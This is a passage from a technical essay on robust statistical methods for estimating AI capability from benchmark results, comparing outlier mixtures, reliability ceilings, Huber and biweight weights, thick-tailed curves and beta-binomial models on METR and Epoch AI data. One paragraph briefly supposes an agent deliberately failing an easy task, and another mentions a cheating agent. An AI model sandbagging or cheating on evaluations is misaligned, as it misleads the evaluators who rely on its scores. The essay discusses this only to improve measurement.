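The first problem is that the outlier share can be too small for the data. Suppose the outlier share ε is 0.02, so that no prediction can exceed 99%, and a model fails ten of 100 very short tasks. A curve that predicts 90% success on those tasks makes this result about two million times more probable than a curve that predicts 99%. That ratio is far smaller than in the ordinary fit, but it still strongly favors a flatter slope.

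This probably explains why the reliability ceiling changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizons so little. Judging from METR's figures, the ceiling lowered the 50% horizon by about an hour and raised the 80% horizon by about seven minutes, much less than METR changed them by editing out the failures on tasks under 15 minutes. If Opus 4.6 fails such tasks much more often than one time in 200, a 99.5% ceiling leaves most of the distortion in place.

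However, the mixture can discount more than a fraction ε of the results. In the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary items and 50 failures on very easy ones, almost 5% of the results are anomalous. With ε = 0.02 the estimate is still 1.12, because the formula for each weight depends on how improbable that result is, not on how many other anomalies there are. METR's fit is more vulnerable because its slope is free, so the curve can flatten to fit the failures.

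Clustered anomalies are a separate problem because the mixture models each result as an outlier or not, independently of the others. Suppose a task is broken and a model with a 90% chance of passing it fails all six runs. A single failure is not very surprising, so each keeps 91% of its weight, and the broken task counts as almost six full failures. Modeling the six runs together, as either all outliers or all normal, would fix this. Six independent failures have a one-in-a-million chance under the capability model, so their weight would fall to about 0.0001.

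But this remedy can hide real incapacity. A model may fail every run of a task because the task is harder for it than the human time suggests. A mixture that treats runs as independent and uses one random draw per task to decide whether its results are anomalous would set aside many such failures. As a compromise, METR tried combining a ceiling with a success chance that varies between tasks but is the same for all of a model's runs on a task. When the predicted chance is 99%, six failures in a row have a probability of about six in a million under this approach, compared with one in a trillion if runs are independent. The failures are still surprising, but a much smaller departure from the curve can explain them.

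The mixture's likelihood can also have several peaks, because different abilities make different results look like outliers. The ordinary likelihood for ability, with fixed item parameters, has only one. Suppose a model passes five of ten easy items (b = −3) and five of ten hard items (b = 3), all with a discrimination of 2. The ordinary estimate is 0. With ε = 0.02, the mixture's likelihood has two equally high peaks, near −3 and near 3. The outliers are the passes on hard items at the lower peak and the failures on easy items at the upper peak. The results are about a million times more probable at either peak than at an ability of 0. The evaluator should probably not report a single ability in this case.

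The estimate can also jump. If the model that passed 15 of 20 ordinary items fails ten very easy items instead of one, the mixture's estimate of its ability is still about 1.1. After an eleventh failure, the highest peak is at about −4.2, where the 15 passes have become the surprising results. A search that starts near the old estimate will stay at 1.1 and miss the higher peak. Land and Bikel had the same problem with real data. For one item with a wrong answer key, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.73, but a different starting point led to a solution in which stronger models did worse. Running the fit from several starting points, and reporting when the results differ, is a simple precaution.

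### "Not explained by ability" does not mean "measurement error"

A low weight means only that the model's estimated ability explains the result badly, whatever the cause. A weight of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the test went wrong, because the calculation compares only two explanations, the capability formula and a coin flip, and gives a weight even to a result that fits neither.

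Psychologists made a similar mistake about lapses. For years they commonly attributed lapses to inattention or motor errors, and fitted a constant error rate to keep them from distorting the curve. Pisupati and colleagues tested the inattention explanation in rats by comparing two kinds of trial that were equally noticeable, since both had clicks and flashes. In one kind the flashes matched the clicks, and in the other they came at a rate close to the dividing line, so they helped the rat little. Inattention should produce the same lapse rate in both, but the rats lapsed more often when the flashes were unhelpful. When the researchers changed the reward for one of the two responses, only the lapses involving that response changed. They concluded that the rats were sometimes trying the option that looked worse in case it paid off. The lapse term had improved the estimates of the rats' perception,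 but the errors it accounted for were part of how the rats made decisions.

*Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024) traces some apparent lapses to the influence of earlier trials on the current choice. *The No-U-Turn sampler and its mixture-modeling revision* (2026) notes that in exams, a ceiling can correct for errors by able students who lack motivation when little is at stake. Because these students could have answered correctly, the adjustment gives a better estimate of their ability, but a worse prediction of what they will do the next time little is at stake.

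If an AI agent abandons one easy task in a thousand, or deliberately gets it wrong, that failure gets a weight of about 0.09 when P is 0.999 and ε is 0.02, the same weight as a crashed run. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to look beyond the pass or fail result, for instance at the agent's transcript, the grader's output or a repeat of the run.

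## Other ways to limit the influence of surprising results

Psychologists were using robust estimates of ability long before anyone scored an AI model. The two classical ones multiply each result's contribution to the likelihood equation by a weight, as the mixture does, but the weight comes from the distance between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

$$t = a(\theta - b), \qquad \sum_i w(t_i)\, a_i (x_i - P_i) = 0$$

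A t of 0 means an even chance of passing, 2.2 means a 90% chance and 4.6 means a 99% chance. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives both weight functions. The *biweight*, from Mislevy and Bock (1982), is

$$w(t) = \left(1 - \frac{t^2}{16}\right)^2 \text{ if } |t| \le 4, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

and the *Huber estimator*, from Schuster and Yuan (2011), is

$$w(t) = 1 \text{ if } |t| \le 1, \quad \text{otherwise } \frac{1}{|t|}$$

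In the 20-item example, failing one very easy item (a = 2, b = −4) lowered the ordinary estimate from 1.10 to 0.62. At an ability of 1.10, the easy item has a t of about 10, so the biweight gives it no weight. The other 20 items have equal weights, which cancel out of the equation, so the estimate is 1.10 again. The Huber estimator still gives the easy item a weight of about 0.1, so its estimate is about 1.04.

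The Huber weight removes the extra pull that came from the easy item's high discrimination. Once t is above 1, the pull of an unexpected failure is about a divided by a(θ − b), so the discrimination a cancels and the pull depends only on the distance between the ability θ and the item's difficulty b.

### Why a pass loses weight too

The weight depends on t, which does not depend on whether the model passed. Both estimators therefore discount every result on an item far from the model's ability, even those the formula predicted, while the mixture discounts only the surprising results.

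| Chance of passing | t | Biweight, pass or failure | Huber, pass or failure | Mixture (ε = 0.02), failure | Mixture, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

This difference comes from how passes and failures balance. If a model has a 99% chance of passing an item, it should pass 99 times for every failure, and those 99 small upward pulls have to cancel one large downward pull. A method that halved the failure's pull and left the passes alone would overestimate the model even when nothing had gone wrong. Because there are only two possible outcomes, an estimator that is right on average under the plain item response model has to discount both by the same factor. The mixture can discount them unequally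 because it assigns failures a higher probability than the plain model does, which is why its estimate in the example, unlike the biweight's, was slightly too high even before the easy item was added.

Discounting expected passes makes the ability estimate somewhat less precise. Sinharay notes that the usual formula for the error of an ability estimate does not seem to hold for robust estimates, and gives the variance as Σw²I / (ΣwI)², where I = a²P(1 − P) is the information in an item. On a test where half the items have a 50% chance of success and half have a 90% chance, all with the same discrimination, the biweight's variance under this formula is about 7% larger than the ordinary estimate's, which seems a small loss.

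The biweight's cutoff is a bigger worry because it completely removes any item that the model has more than a 98.2% chance of passing, however many such items the model fails. In the worked example, an ability of 1.10 would still solve the equation if the model had failed a hundred very easy items, whereas the mixture's highest peak moved to a much lower ability after eleven such failures.

The cutoff can also give every item a weight of zero. The earlier model passed half of ten easy items (b = −3) and half of ten hard ones (b = 3), all with a discrimination of 2. At any ability between −1 and 1, all 20 items are at least 4 units away after multiplying by the discrimination, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 and every ability in that range is a solution. There are also solutions at −3 and 3. The Huber equation has three solutions, near −2.9, 0 and 2.9, so both estimators need several starting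 points, as the mixture does.

### Replacing the logarithm

The ordinary fit is fragile because it adds up logarithms, and the logarithm of a small probability has no lower limit. *Divergence-based* estimation replaces the logarithm with a function that does have one. If q is the probability that the fitted model gave to what happened, the fit replaces log q with

$$\frac{q^c - 1}{c}$$

where c is a tuning constant, usually between 0 and 1. As c approaches 0, this turns back into log q. With c = 0.3, it can never fall below −3.3. (The name comes from measures of the distance, or divergence, between the data and the fitted distribution. This one is the *density power divergence*.)

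The derivative of the new term is the derivative of log q multiplied by q<sup>c</sup>, so q<sup>c</sup> acts as a weight on each result. With c = 0.3, a failure that had a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.01<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.25, and a pass that had a 99% chance gets a weight of 0.997.

This would upset the balance between passes and failures, so the method subtracts a correction equal to the average weighted contribution. Queiroz and Ferrari (2026), in *Robust inference in inflated beta regression*, write it out for yes-or-no data. In the notation used here, a result's contribution after the correction is

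$$a(x - P)\left[P(1-P)^c + (1-P)P^c\right]$$

The term in brackets is the same for a pass and a failure. For the item with a 99% chance of success, it is 0.26, so both results keep 26% of their influence. When applied to one result at a time, the divergence is therefore another method similar to the biweight, except that its weight never reaches zero.

*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* applies the idea to a test-taker's whole pattern of answers when estimating item difficulties in the Rasch model. Here q is the probability of that pattern. Because there are many possible patterns, the method can discount strange ones more than ordinary ones. In a simulation with five items and 2,000 test-takers, the strangest patterns were those of people who failed the easiest items and passed the hardest. The pattern of failing the three easiest items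 and passing the two hardest had an influence of 17.2 on the difficulty estimates in the ordinary fit and 1.8 with c = 0.3.

The one exception was people who passed everything or failed everything, who gained influence. The influence of a perfect pattern rose from 9.4 to 12.0, because each answer in it agrees with all the others. This could matter in AI evaluation, where the strongest models often come close to a perfect score. More robustness is therefore not always better. The largest influence that any pattern could have was 17.2 in the ordinary fit, 10.3 with c = 0.1, 12.0 with c = 0.3 and 13.5 with c = 0.5.

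A harder obstacle is that AI evaluators usually have many items and few test-takers. The SWE-bench matrix, for example, has 500 items and 134 test-takers. The method estimates all item difficulties together, and it became less accurate when the test was long relative to the number of test-takers. The simulations used at most 45 items and at least 500 people.

The evaluator also has to choose c. Queiroz and Ferrari use an algorithm that starts c at zero and raises it only until the estimates stop changing much from one value to the next. On uncontaminated simulated data, c stayed at zero, which gives the ordinary fit. An evaluator could choose the outlier share of a mixture in the same way.

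### Squared error and thicker tails

Setting c to 1 gives a method that most readers will know. Apart from constants, the fit then minimises the squared difference between result and prediction:

$$\sum_i (x_i - P_i)^2$$

The worst possible error on one result is now 1, whereas the logarithm's penalty has no limit. Differentiating with respect to ability gives each result a contribution proportional to

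$$a(x - P) \cdot P(1 - P)$$

which is the ordinary contribution times P(1 − P). Relative to an item with an even chance, an item with a 90% chance keeps 36% of its weight and one with a 99% chance keeps 4%. In the 20-item example the estimate is 1.10.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes squared-error fits among its alternatives to the standard curve. It also tries changing the curve itself. The logistic curve has thin tails, meaning that its predictions approach 100% very quickly as tasks get shorter. METR's thick-tailed replacement is the Cauchy curve:

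$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z), \qquad z = \beta(\log h - \log t)$$

Here t is again the human time for the task and h is the time horizon. At z = 10, the logistic curve predicts a 99.995% chance of success and the Cauchy curve predicts 96.8%, so the Cauchy fit does not have to change much to account for a failure there. As tasks get easier, the downward pull of a failure shrinks roughly as 1/z under the Cauchy curve, instead of levelling off at its maximum as it does under the logistic curve. A failure at z = 10 therefore pulls about half as hard as one at z = 5.

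The Cauchy fit helps even more with the slope. In the logistic fit, a failure's effect on the slope grows without limit as tasks get shorter. In the Cauchy fit, the failure's pull shrinks as its distance from the horizon grows, so the product of the two, which is its effect on the slope, levels off. Failures on five-minute tasks can then no longer flatten the curve just because they are far from a 12-hour horizon.

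Like the mixture, the Cauchy curve accommodates surprising results by predicting more of them, but it may predict too many. Its predicted chance of success reaches 99% only at z = 32, and it gives a weak model a 3% chance at z = −10, on tasks that should be hopeless. A mixture lets the evaluator set the lowest and highest predicted chances directly, through ε, without changing the shape of the curve in between.

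METR also tries a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, with task failure in place of death. This would do little to limit the influence of surprising failures on very short tasks, because the curve's predicted failure rate on those tasks shrinks as a power of task length, just as the logistic curve's does. The two curves differ mainly on long tasks.

The most drastic option is not to fit a single formula to the whole range of task lengths. One of METR's methods instead averages the success rate over tasks within a factor of two of a given length, so a failure on a five-minute task has no effect on the estimate for 12-hour tasks. The drawbacks are that each estimate rests on few tasks and that the estimated success rate can rise as tasks get longer.

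### Discounting whole items

All of these methods except the one that estimates difficulty use items whose difficulty and discrimination are already settled. An evaluator can also act earlier, by keeping bad items out of the test.

*Fluid Benchmarking*, the method that Hofmann and colleagues proposed, does this indirectly. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks. The test then adapts to the model taking it. After each answer the method re-estimates ability and picks the unused item with the most information at that ability:

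$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

A wrong answer key tends to lower an item's estimated discrimination. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so an item with half the usual discrimination gives a quarter of the usual information, and Fluid Benchmarking rarely picks it. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on a set of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that other researchers had examined for label errors. A random selection of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for a Fluid Benchmarking selection.

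They tested the method on six language models, using 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each. The table gives averages for 100-item tests. Rank distance is how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on another benchmark of the same capability. Variation is how much the score fluctuated between consecutive checkpoints, relative to its overall change.

| Method | Rank distance | Variation |
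|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Estimating ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance. The improvement in variation comes mostly from choosing the items. With 500 random items, estimated ability varied slightly more than plain accuracy (10.9 against 10.2).

This protects a score from an item that is wrong for everyone, but not from a crashed run or a cheating agent on a good item. It also makes rare failures harder to study. An item with a 99% chance of success carries about a twenty-fifth of the information of an equally discriminating item with an even chance, so an adaptive test will seldom give it to a strong model and will miss most of the rare failures on such items. A mixture discounts these failures but still records them.

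A sound item can also have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues first tried fitting one item response model to all six benchmarks together. Amber-6.7B, one of their test models, got worse during training at TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but its estimated ability went up. The fit had emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement. The same weighting that filters out wrong answer keys had therefore hidden a real decline in truthfulness. This was one reason they fitted each benchmark separately.

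### Discounting whole benchmarks

Some of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index are noisier than others. Epoch AI therefore estimates a separate noise level, σ<sub>b</sub>, for each one, and treats a model's score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\varphi_b,\ (1-\mu)\varphi_b\big), \qquad \varphi_b = \frac{1 - 4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

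Here μ is the score the logistic curve predicts from the model's capability, and φ<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's precision. The standard deviation of the score is σ<sub>b</sub> when μ is one half, and shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1. A benchmark with scattered results gets a large σ<sub>b</sub> and counts for less. This is a sensible way to handle a benchmark that is always noisy, but a reliable benchmark that goes badly wrong once is a different problem.

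The likelihood equation for beta-distributed scores, which Queiroz and Ferrari set out, shows why. A score y contributes to the estimate of capability in proportion to

$$\varphi_b\,\left(\log\frac{y}{1-y} - m\right)$$

where m is the value of the logarithm that the fit expects. Neither factor limits the damage. The logarithm has no bound as y approaches 0 or 1, so the only limit is Epoch AI's practice of trimming scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The precision in front is largest for the most reliable benchmarks. If a model should score 80% and a fault gives it 20%, the bad score pulls about 16 times as hard on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.05 as on one with a noise level of 0.2.

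But the fit estimates the noise level from all the models' scores, so one wild score will raise it. To see how much this helps, suppose a model takes five benchmarks of equal difficulty and slope. It scores 80% on four of them, which have a noise level of 0.1. It should also score 80% on the fifth, which has a noise level of 0.05, but the grader breaks. Another 49 models, also expected to score 80%, have taken the fifth benchmark without trouble. The table leaves out Epoch AI's priors and keeps every difficulty and slope fixed.

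| Recorded score on the fifth benchmark | Its noise level in the fit | Expected score implied by the model's estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no fault) | 0.05 | 79% |
| 20% | held at 0.05 | 49% |
| 20% | re-estimated as 0.08 | 65% |
| 0% | held at 0.05 | 7% |
| 0% | re-estimated as 0.18 | 70% |

Re-estimating the noise therefore only partly limits the influence of an extreme score. It helps more when the score is more extreme, because the fit then gives the benchmark almost no weight. But this also removes the benchmark's influence on the estimates for the other 49 models, whose scores were fine. The protection is weaker for benchmarks with many scores, since one score among several hundred barely changes the estimated noise level.

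Ordinary beta regression, which models proportions, is very sensitive to outliers. Ribeiro and Ferrari (2020), in *Robust estimation in beta regression via maximum Lq-likelihood*, and Maluf, Ferrari and Queiroz (2022), in *Robust beta regression through the logit transformation*, developed alternatives for this reason. In an example by Queiroz and Ferrari, replacing 5% of the proportions with much higher ones changed an estimated slope from −2.08 to −0.94, when the true value was −2. The estimated precision fell from about 120 to about 15, which in Epoch AI's terms is a rise in the noise level from 0.05 to 0.13.

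One way to limit the influence of a surprising score is to weight each score by a power of its probability density, as in the divergence method. The plain version of this method can break down on a nearly saturated benchmark, because the beta density goes to infinity at 100% when the noise level is 0.1 and the expected score is above about 96%. Maluf and colleagues avoid this by working with the log-odds of the score, whose density stays finite.

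A simpler option would be a mixture that allows, say, a 2% chance that any score came from a flat distribution between 0 and 1. In the example, the faulty 20% would lose almost all its weight, the model's expected score would stay at 79%, and the benchmark would stay reliable for the other 49 models. But the index would also ignore a real weakness, such as that of a model that scores 20% on a test of images and 80% on everything else.

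### The methods compared

| Method | What it discounts | Direction | Can the weight reach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust mixture with a coin flip | Surprising results | Unexpected failures and unexpected passes | No, but it can come very close |
| Biweight | All results on items far from the model's ability | Passes and failures equally | Yes, when t is 4 or more in either direction |
| Huber estimator | All results on items far from the model's ability | Passes and failures equally | No, it falls as 1/\|t\| |
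| Divergence, one result at a time | All results on items far from the model's ability | Passes and failures equally | No |
| Divergence, whole patterns | Improbable patterns of answers | Either, but all-pass and all-fail patterns can gain influence | No |
| Squared error | All results on items far from the model's ability | Passes and failures equally | No |
| Cauchy curve | Surprising results | Unexpected failures and unexpected passes | No, it falls roughly as 1/z |
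| Rolling average | Results on tasks of a different length | Passes and failures equally | Yes, beyond a factor of two in length |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Items with low discrimination or far from the model's ability | Passes and failures equally | Yes, the model never takes the item |
| Epoch AI's noise levels | Benchmarks with scattered scores, for every model | High and low scores | No |

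## Whether robust estimates are more reliable

Limiting the influence of surprising results makes a score steadier, but a steady score can still be wrong. A robust estimate could be more reliable in three senses, and an estimator can do well on one and badly on another. First, it could come closer to a model's true ability. Nobody knows the true ability of a real AI model, so statisticians test this on simulated results, where they set the ability themselves. Second, it could give better predictions, which an evaluator can test by leaving some results out of the fit and then predicting them. Third, it could produce a ranking that changes less when the evaluator swaps items or alters the analysis.

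### Error against a known truth

To see how much a robust estimate can help, suppose a strong model takes 1,000 items, all with a discrimination of 1. It has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 items and a 99.75% chance of passing each of the other 900. The table gives the error in each method's ability estimate if passes occur at exactly their expected rate, first with no faults and then with faults in a random 2% of results.

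| Method | No faults | 2% of results become coin flips | 2% of results become failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | 0 | −0.33 | −0.70 |
| Coin-flip mixture, ε = 0.02 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Reliability ceiling, ε = 0.005 | +0.07 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Biweight | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The ordinary estimate has a standard error of about 0.19 on this test, so an error of −0.70 is far outside the noise. An error that large would lead an evaluator to expect a 33% pass rate on items where the model really has an even chance. The coin-flip mixture gets the middle column exactly right because its assumption about the faults is true there. The last column is a fairer test, since the mixture assumes that half of all outliers are passes and none are. The mixture still removes more than four-fifths of the error there. The ceiling METR tried, 99.5%, allows for only a quarter of the faults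 and removes two-thirds of the error.

None of the methods gets the last column completely right, because some of the faults fall on items that the model has an even chance of passing. A crashed run on such an item looks like any other failure, so no weighting scheme can detect it.

This protection reduces accuracy only slightly on clean data. The biweight raises the standard error from 0.19 to 0.20. The coin-flip mixture leaves the standard error almost unchanged but overestimates ability by 0.07, about a third of a standard error. That bias matters more on a larger test. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.06, but the bias would still be 0.07.

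The biweight has the best numbers because it gives no weight to the 900 easy items, which cause most of the distortion. Whether this is an advantage depends on where the extra failures came from. If the model produced them, the "true" ability in the table describes the model only when it doesn't slip.

Psychologists have run simulations of this kind for human tests. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* reports that its divergence-based fits beat existing methods under various conditions, including some with aberrant responses. It also reports that a larger tuning constant gives more protection against such responses but less precision. However, the simulations had far more people than items, and they measured errors in item difficulty, not in people's ability.

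The same paper discusses the common alternative of dropping or down-weighting whole test-takers whose answers look odd. This discards information and uses the same data twice, first to choose the weights and then to estimate the parameters. AI evaluators have another reason to avoid it, because the odd test-taker may be the model they want to measure.

### Few models and many items

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well item response models work with few test-takers and many items. Across 18,000 conditions, they simulated response matrices under three common item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks. They then fitted the matrices with four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks.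 The tools that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

Jiang and colleagues generated their results from item response models, so these problems can arise even when no grader is broken. A robust estimator does not fix these problems and may be affected by them too, because it uses the estimated item parameters to identify surprising results.

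This can happen when the models used to calibrate an item have similar abilities. Suppose they all have an ability of about 1, and 73% of them pass the item. A discrimination of 1 with a difficulty of 0 fits this perfectly, and so does a discrimination of 2 with a difficulty of 0.5. Now suppose a much stronger model, with an ability of 4, fails the item. Under the first pair, it had a 98.2% chance of passing, and a mixture with ε = 0.02 gives the failure a weight of 0.64. Under the second pair, the chance was 99.9% and the weight is 0.08, and the calibration data can't determine which weight is right.

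Discrimination also seems to be the weak point in practice. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted item response models to about 100 language models on two multilingual benchmarks. Two fitting methods agreed closely on item difficulty when every item had the same discrimination. But when discrimination could vary between items, the discrimination estimates collapsed under one of the methods, stochastic variational inference, which is a fast approximation for large data sets.

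Difficulty estimates can look reliable with far fewer models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) re-estimated difficulties after leaving out each of 12 models in turn. The lowest correlation with the original estimates was about 0.91, and the averages were above 0.97. This is a lenient test because each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models. Agreement between the estimates also doesn't rule out an error they all share.

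Estimating each benchmark's reliability from the data can fail when scores are sparse. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. A separate noise level for each benchmark would have let the fit give less weight to erratic benchmarks, as Epoch AI's index does. But the estimated noise fell toward zero on benchmarks with few scores. With only two scores, for example, a benchmark's difficulty and slope can be adjusted to match both exactly, so a barely tested benchmark looks perfectly reliable. Zhu therefore used one noise level for all benchmarks. A beta likelihood had no maximum on these data.

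Evaluators can use simulation to check whether robust estimates are more reliable for their own data. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues recovered item parameters poorly with 30 test-takers, and they recommend that evaluators simulate data from their own fitted model. The evaluator treats the estimated abilities and item parameters as true, generates artificial results from them, refits the model, and checks how close the new estimates are to the original ones. With little extra work, the evaluator could also corrupt 2% of the artificial results before refitting and compare how closely an ordinary fit and a robust fit recover the original values.

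None of the studies discussed here did that with a robust mixture, and none planted known faults in real AI results to see whether a mixture recovered the right score. The case that robust mixtures reduce error in AI evaluation therefore rests on calculations like the one above and on simulations of human tests. The calculations are convincing when faults are scattered over easy items and the item parameters are accurately estimated, but much less so for a benchmark calibrated on 30 models.

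### Predicting unseen results

Held-out prediction uses real results, but it tests something slightly different from the accuracy of the ability estimate. In the 1,000-item example with 2% forced failures, the biweight comes closest to the true ability, but it predicts that the model will fail about one easy item in 390, while the recorded rate is one in 45. *Log loss*, a common way to grade predictions, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the fit gave to what happened. If faults continue at the same rate, the biweight's log loss on new results is 0.192, worse than the ordinary fit's 0.186. The mixture does better, at 0.169, because its predictions include the outlier component. Under squared error, the biweight beats the ordinary fit.

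A robust method can predict held-out data less accurately than a non-robust one because it correctly ignored faults that the held-out data also contains. Mixtures and ceilings avoid this problem if the evaluator includes the outlier component when predicting.

In March 2026, METR made the most direct comparison on AI data by refitting its time horizon data in eleven other ways. These included a slope common to all AI models, a reliability ceiling, thick-tailed and survival curves, squared-error fits, and four methods with no fixed formula. Among reasonable methods, the longest 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest. Most other models' horizons varied less. The alternatives mostly shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and lengthened some 80% horizons by up to 100%.

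METR used *task families*, groups of similar tasks, to test which fits predicted best. For each pairing of an AI model and a family, it refitted the curve without that model's results on that family, then predicted those results. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, since a near-copy of the missing task might remain in the data. METR scored the predictions by both likelihood and squared error.

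The common slope performed best on both measures. The ordinary logistic fit, the reliability ceiling, the Weibull curve and a local regression performed about equally well. METR did not include the Cauchy curve or the squared-error fits in that group, although both limit the influence of surprising failures more strongly than the ceiling does.

The reliability ceiling is a kind of robust mixture, so this comparison is the closest thing to a test of a robust mixture on real AI results. The fit with the ceiling did about as well as the ordinary fit. That is weak evidence against the ceiling, because the comparison had little power to tell good fits from bad ones. It barely separated METR's older fit, which mistakenly penalized steep slopes, from the corrected one, even though the correction shortened some 50% horizons by up to 20%. A larger outlier share might also have done better or worse.

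The success of the common slope is more informative, because a common slope limits how much failures on short tasks affect the estimate without discounting any results. METR first tried pulling each model's slope partway towards the average, and found that predictions kept improving as it pulled harder.

#### Scores for the horizon itself

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* repeated the comparison in October with stricter grading. It divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and graded the predictions in 12 ways by combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The common slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12.

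Two of the scoring rules evaluate the horizon directly. For the 50% horizon, the penalty is 0.5 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and for each success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for each failure on a shorter task and 0.2 points for each success on a longer one.

Surprising failures on short tasks cannot distort this kind of grade. Suppose two fits put a model's 50% horizon at 9 hours and 12 hours. Both lose half a point for a failed five-minute task, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and only tasks of between 9 and 12 hours can separate them. There are few such tasks, so the grade is noisy. The paper therefore averages it over nearby success rates, from 45% to 55% for the 50% horizon. This grade, with every task counting equally, was the only one on which the common slope lost.

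The paper's own two fits beat the common slope on all 12 grades, at least in their central estimates. Both use the data to estimate a curve from human time to difficulty, shared by all the AI models, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are, on average, hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes.

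Some results that look anomalous under METR's curve are therefore ordinary under a better one. If a model with a horizon of a few minutes passes several half-hour tasks, a mixture would treat those passes as possible outliers, even though the curve's assumed shape is wrong. It makes sense to fix the curve before discounting results that don't fit it.

The improvement was mainly in models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the fits were nearly identical, so this reanalysis does not settle how long Opus 4.6's horizon is.

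#### Errors in the task times

By default, all of these fits treat the human completion time as correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a task has no successful attempts, METR uses expert guesses, and it estimates that 80% of these fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

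METR corrected for this with a method called SIMEX. It added extra random error to the task times, using 200 simulated data sets for each amount of error, and measured how much the horizon grew. It then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon | 80% horizon, corrected |
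|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Common slope | 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

Before the correction, the longest 50% horizon in the table is about 43% above the shortest, and afterwards it is 15% above. Much of the apparent disagreement between estimators may therefore have come from errors in the task times, which affected the common-slope fit much less. The correction was as large for the fit with a ceiling as for the ordinary fit, which is unsurprising because a ceiling protects against odd results but not against wrong human times.

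The corrected figures are very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from zero to a 150% increase. A cruder remedy, capping all task times at 8 hours, shortened recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the alternative fits fall within that range.

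The evidence supports sharing information across models and getting the shape of the curve right to improve predictions. It does not yet show that discounting surprising results helps.

### Repeated runs

There is better evidence for a different kind of discounting, which reduces the weight of repeated runs. If an agent attempts a task n times, the variance of its success rate is

$$\frac{P(1-P)}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

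where ρ is the correlation between runs. The runs are then worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the value METR assumed in one of its alternative fits, six runs are worth four. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.7, and no number of runs is ever worth more than two. A *beta-binomial* model builds this in by giving each pairing of agent and task its own chance of success, which it draws from a beta distribution around the predicted one. An ordinary binomial model sets ρ to zero.

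*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws. On its held-out data, the beta-binomial version of the Rasch model beat the binomial version by 155 points of estimated log score, with a standard error of 21. Giving each security flaw its own discrimination did not improve the score, which was 5.6 points lower with a standard error of 6.3. Evaluators with similar data could leave out the discriminations, which would also keep failures on highly discriminating items from having extra influence on the capability estimate.

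Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, got a similar result on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The beta-binomial model fitted both much better. It barely changed the agents' ranking (rank correlations were at least 0.995), but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. An evaluator using those methods could claim that one agent is better than another when the data don't support it.

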